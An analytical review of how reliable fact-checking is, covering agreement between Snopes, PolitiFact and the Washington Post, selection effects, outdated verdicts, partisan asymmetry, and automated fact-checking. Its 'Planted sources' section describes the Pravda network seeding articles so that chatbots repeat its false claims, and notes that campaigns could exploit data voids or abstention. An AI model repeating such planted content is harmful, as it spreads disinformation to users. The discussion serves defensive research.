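Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had generalised too far and had not measured how common some of these faults were. She presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and argued that fact-checking remains useful as long as politicians practise unambiguous deception. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims in advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns that at least two of three leading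 fact-checkers had examined. It also found high consistency, with agreement rates of 95% to 100% for every combination of fact-checkers.

In a rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) objected that agreement does not prove accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree only because they share political biases. He also said that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

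Uscinski is right that agreement alone cannot rule out a shared bias. Politically mixed raters offer a better test. The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, describes a 2021 study in which Allen and colleagues found that small, politically balanced crowds of ordinary people could rate articles as well as professional fact-checkers. If the professionals' verdicts came mainly from liberal bias, a crowd with equal numbers from each side should have reached noticeably different ones. But a crowd's average can hide a split between its members. The result also does not answer the objection about predictions, since even a balanced crowd in 2008 could not have known whether Obama would keep the promise.

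### How often fact-checkers agree

Lee and colleagues compared 11,639 fact-checks by Snopes with 10,710 by PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. They used software to find claims that both organisations had checked, then manually examined those with different ratings. Only 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4%) had a match. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these (69.6%). The table shows why the other 228 ratings differed.

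| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "satire" | 98 |
| The two focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found a claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues count one real contradiction among 749 claims. It was a dispute about the wording of a column in which the politician Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Posts online reported this as a remark about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" referred to immigrants and rated the report mostly true, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it mostly false.

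"One in 749" is a generous count, however, because some of the 59 differences in focus were also disagreements about what a claim meant. For example, when a claim spread that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, Snopes rated it false because salaries had not changed, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because their office budgets had increased. Without the 57 mismatched pairs, 692 claims remain, and the organisations differed on 73 of them (11%) because of focus, timing or a contradiction.

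Disagreement between fact-checkers' ratings also limits what a benchmark can measure. If Snopes' ratings were the ground truth, a program that always copied PolitiFact's rating would be right on only about 70% of the matched claims.

In a 2018 study, Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact's ratings of statements by 2016 presidential candidates with those of The Washington Post's Fact Checker. According to Lee and colleagues, both had checked only 10% of the statements. The two agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

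Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in statements that Donald Trump made as president. PolitiFact uses labels from "true" to "pants on fire", and the Washington Post gave up to four "Pinocchios". The 109 statements rated by both showed a moderate correlation of 0.45. The two almost always agreed on "pants on fire" statements, but the number of Pinocchios for "half true" statements looked random. For example, they disagreed about Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact called it half true because Trump had received an award for donating land.

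Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers differ over which statements to check and how severely to rate them, but hardly ever over whether a statement is true or false. Their data can't fully support this, because the Post's database contained only statements it considered false or misleading. A statement the Post had checked and found true therefore can't be distinguished from one it had not checked. The database lacked 35% of the statements that PolitiFact had rated half true, compared with about 20% of those it had rated more harshly. Some of these missing statements may be ones on which the two fact-checkers disagreed.

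### How the choice of claims affects agreement

Fact-checkers tend to choose claims they can settle. PolitiFact asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, and FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim that appears to be true. Two organisations that publish mainly on false claims will naturally agree on most of them.

Suppose 1,000 political claims are in circulation, 600 clear and 400 ambiguous, and two organisations would agree on 98% of the clear claims and 60% of the ambiguous ones. If both judged all 1,000, they would agree on about 83%. But if the only claims they both chose to check were 60 clear ones and four ambiguous ones, they would agree on about 96% of those.

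Agreement is lower in studies where researchers choose the items. For Allen and colleagues, three fact-checkers rated the same 207 articles and agreed unanimously on 49.3%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement read like Krippendorff's α, was 0.38. The fact-checkers who rated posts for Renault and colleagues also disagreed often. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since three people are less likely to agree unanimously than two. Lee and colleagues also concluded that most of the differences they found were not real disagreements.

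Selection also helps explain why Lim's results differ from those of Lee and colleagues. Lim studied only statements by presidential candidates, who often use ambiguous language. Snopes covers many subjects besides politics, including hoaxes and rumours that are easier to settle. Lee and colleagues also used software that matched claims by their wording. It may have missed ambiguous claims that the two organisations had summarised differently, which would make agreement look higher than it was.

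Like the fact-checkers in Allen's study, an automated system does not choose what it assesses, because users can send it any claim. Near-perfect agreement on claims that organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact chose to publish is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the system's verdicts can be.

Such comparisons are also becoming harder. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. The Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its writer, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025, so nobody can repeat the comparison with PolitiFact on new statements.

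### Verdicts that go out of date

In 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, then reversed the policy later that year. The correct label for the claim had changed from "false" to "unresolved", not to "true". PolitiFact withdrew its own fact-check that May and called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", in a notice quoted in Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers*.

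Friedman argues that the laboratory-leak theory had strong support from the start because Wuhan had one of the very few laboratories doing the relevant research on bat viruses. This evidence is circumstantial and does not prove a leak. It also concerns a different claim from the one that the virus was man-made, since a virus can escape from a laboratory without having been engineered. Claim matching could easily attach a verdict on "man-made" to a post about a leak.

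Automation makes an outdated verdict more harmful. If software has matched one fact-check to 10,000 posts and the evidence then changes, 10,000 labels are wrong. A platform can correct a label, but if it deleted a post, people who never saw the post will not see the correction either. Software could reduce the problem by storing each verdict with its date and evidence, and flagging it for human review when that evidence changes. PolitiFact's original verdict depended on what certain researchers believed, so growing disagreement among researchers would have been a reason to review it.

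### Differences by party, language and wording

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues argued in 2024 that politically neutral rules can still penalise one side more. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 accounts on one side repeatedly share false stories, compared with 20 of 1,000 on the other. A rule that catches 90% of offenders on each side, with no false positives, will suspend 72 accounts on the first side and 18 on the second, so unequal suspensions alone do not prove bias.

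They do not rule it out either. If the verdicts behind a neutral rule are biased, the suspensions will be too. A fairer test would compare the false positive rate for each side, using labels from politically balanced raters.

Markowitz and colleagues looked for bias by repeating their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days as president. The Post had published 78 fact-checks, far fewer than for Trump's first 100 days, although it used the same team and selection procedure. PolitiFact had rated 11 of Biden's statements half true or worse, and the Post's list included six of them. Markowitz and colleagues see no sign of political bias, but 11 statements are too few to rule it out. The difference in volume could mean that Trump made more false statements, that the Post examined Trump more closely, or both.

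Language can change a model's verdict because it changes which sources the model finds. In the NewsGuard test by Lin and Blachez, AI tools repeated pro-China false claims more often in Mandarin than in English. A person who reads both languages could therefore get different verdicts on the same claim for reasons unrelated to any real dispute about the facts.

The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot finds. A broad question about the war in Ukraine will bring up many reliable reports, while one that uses the exact terms of an obscure rumour may return only the sites that spread it. This effect is central to a dispute about whether Russia has managed to influence chatbots.

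### Planted sources

The Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi and Blachez's audit for NewsGuard, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

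The small study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. Only 8% of the chatbots' answers referred to Pravda websites, and most of those did so to debunk them, according to a passage by the researchers quoted on the website Pulse-Z. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to "data voids", topics on which little reliable information exists, rather than to successful manipulation.

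The first figure counts false claims that a chatbot repeated, while the second counts references to a group of websites, including critical references. The choice of questions also affects the error rate. For example, a chatbot might repeat a false claim in 40% of answers on poorly covered topics and 2% of answers on well-covered ones. Its error rate would be about 31% in a test where three-quarters of the questions concern poorly covered topics, but about 6% if only a tenth do. An article on Riddle, a website about Russia, likewise argues that the two studies are compatible.

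Data voids are probably the better explanation of when chatbots cite such sites, but they do not rule out manipulation, because a campaign still published the false article that the chatbot cited when it had nothing better. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target these voids. An operator could also create a void by inventing a story so obscure that no journalist has written about it. Glockner and colleagues' work on missing counter-evidence suggests that this would often succeed, at least until a fact-checker noticed.

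The problem has continued into 2026. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July that chatbots, including Google's Gemini, had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, in one case to support a claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Such cases show that chatbots can cite sanctioned outlets, but not how often they do.

The remedy depends on how planted articles influence chatbots. If the articles mainly do harm by entering training data, developers need to filter that data. If chatbots mainly find them while searching, developers can make the chatbots give less weight to unreliable sites or decline to answer when they find no other sources. Publishing reliable articles on neglected topics would help in both cases.

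### Alternatives to a true-or-false verdict

A system can abstain from judging contested claims. Suppose that it is right on 95% of 70 clear claims and 50% of 30 contested ones. Abstaining on the contested claims raises its accuracy on the claims it answers from 81.5% to 95%, but the 30 users who asked about the contested claims get no verdict.

This works only if the system can recognise a contested claim. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos cite a 2023 study in which even GPT-4 was poor at detecting ambiguity, though newer models may do better. Annotators' doubts can help identify contested claims. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of whether source texts support AI-generated claims, agreement between annotators fell to an α of 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator had reported being unsure. Developers could use such claims to train a system to abstain. But campaigns could exploit abstention by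 wording their claims vaguely or planting enough conflicting evidence to prevent a verdict.

Another option is to show readers the evidence on both sides. AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence shows that sources disagree but not what they disagree about. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) present CLUE, a method that identifies the passages that conflict or agree and uses them to explain why a model is uncertain. They report that CLUE's explanations were more helpful and informative. CLUE needs access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed chatbot.

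Showing both sides suits a real dispute, but it can make a fabricated dispute look real. A page that gave the Pravda network and a team of war reporters equal space would help the network. The system therefore still has to judge which sources to show and how much weight to give each.

For vague claims, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos propose rewriting the claim so that the evidence clearly supports it. The claim about Cambodia becomes "The king of Cambodia has no political power, but has had influence". They trained models on 1,501 such revisions, and human evaluators judged the best model's rewrites successful 72% of the time. Rewriting a claim is more informative than predicting the distribution of annotators' verdicts, as AmbiFC does, because a reader who learns that 60% would say "refuted" still does not know why. But the rewrite is not meant to represent what the speaker intended, so if a campaign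 uses a vague claim to suggest something false, readers also need to know that the evidence does not support that meaning.

Platforms can also judge behaviour instead of content, as Gleicher said Facebook does with manipulation campaigns. A network of fake accounts breaks the rules whether its posts about the national debt are true, false or a matter of opinion, so the platform can remove it without settling the argument. This is the best option for disputes about values. It does not help someone who wants to know whether a post is true, and sincere users can still repeat the campaign's claims after the fake accounts are removed. It is also, again, difficult to tell a covert campaign from honest activists.
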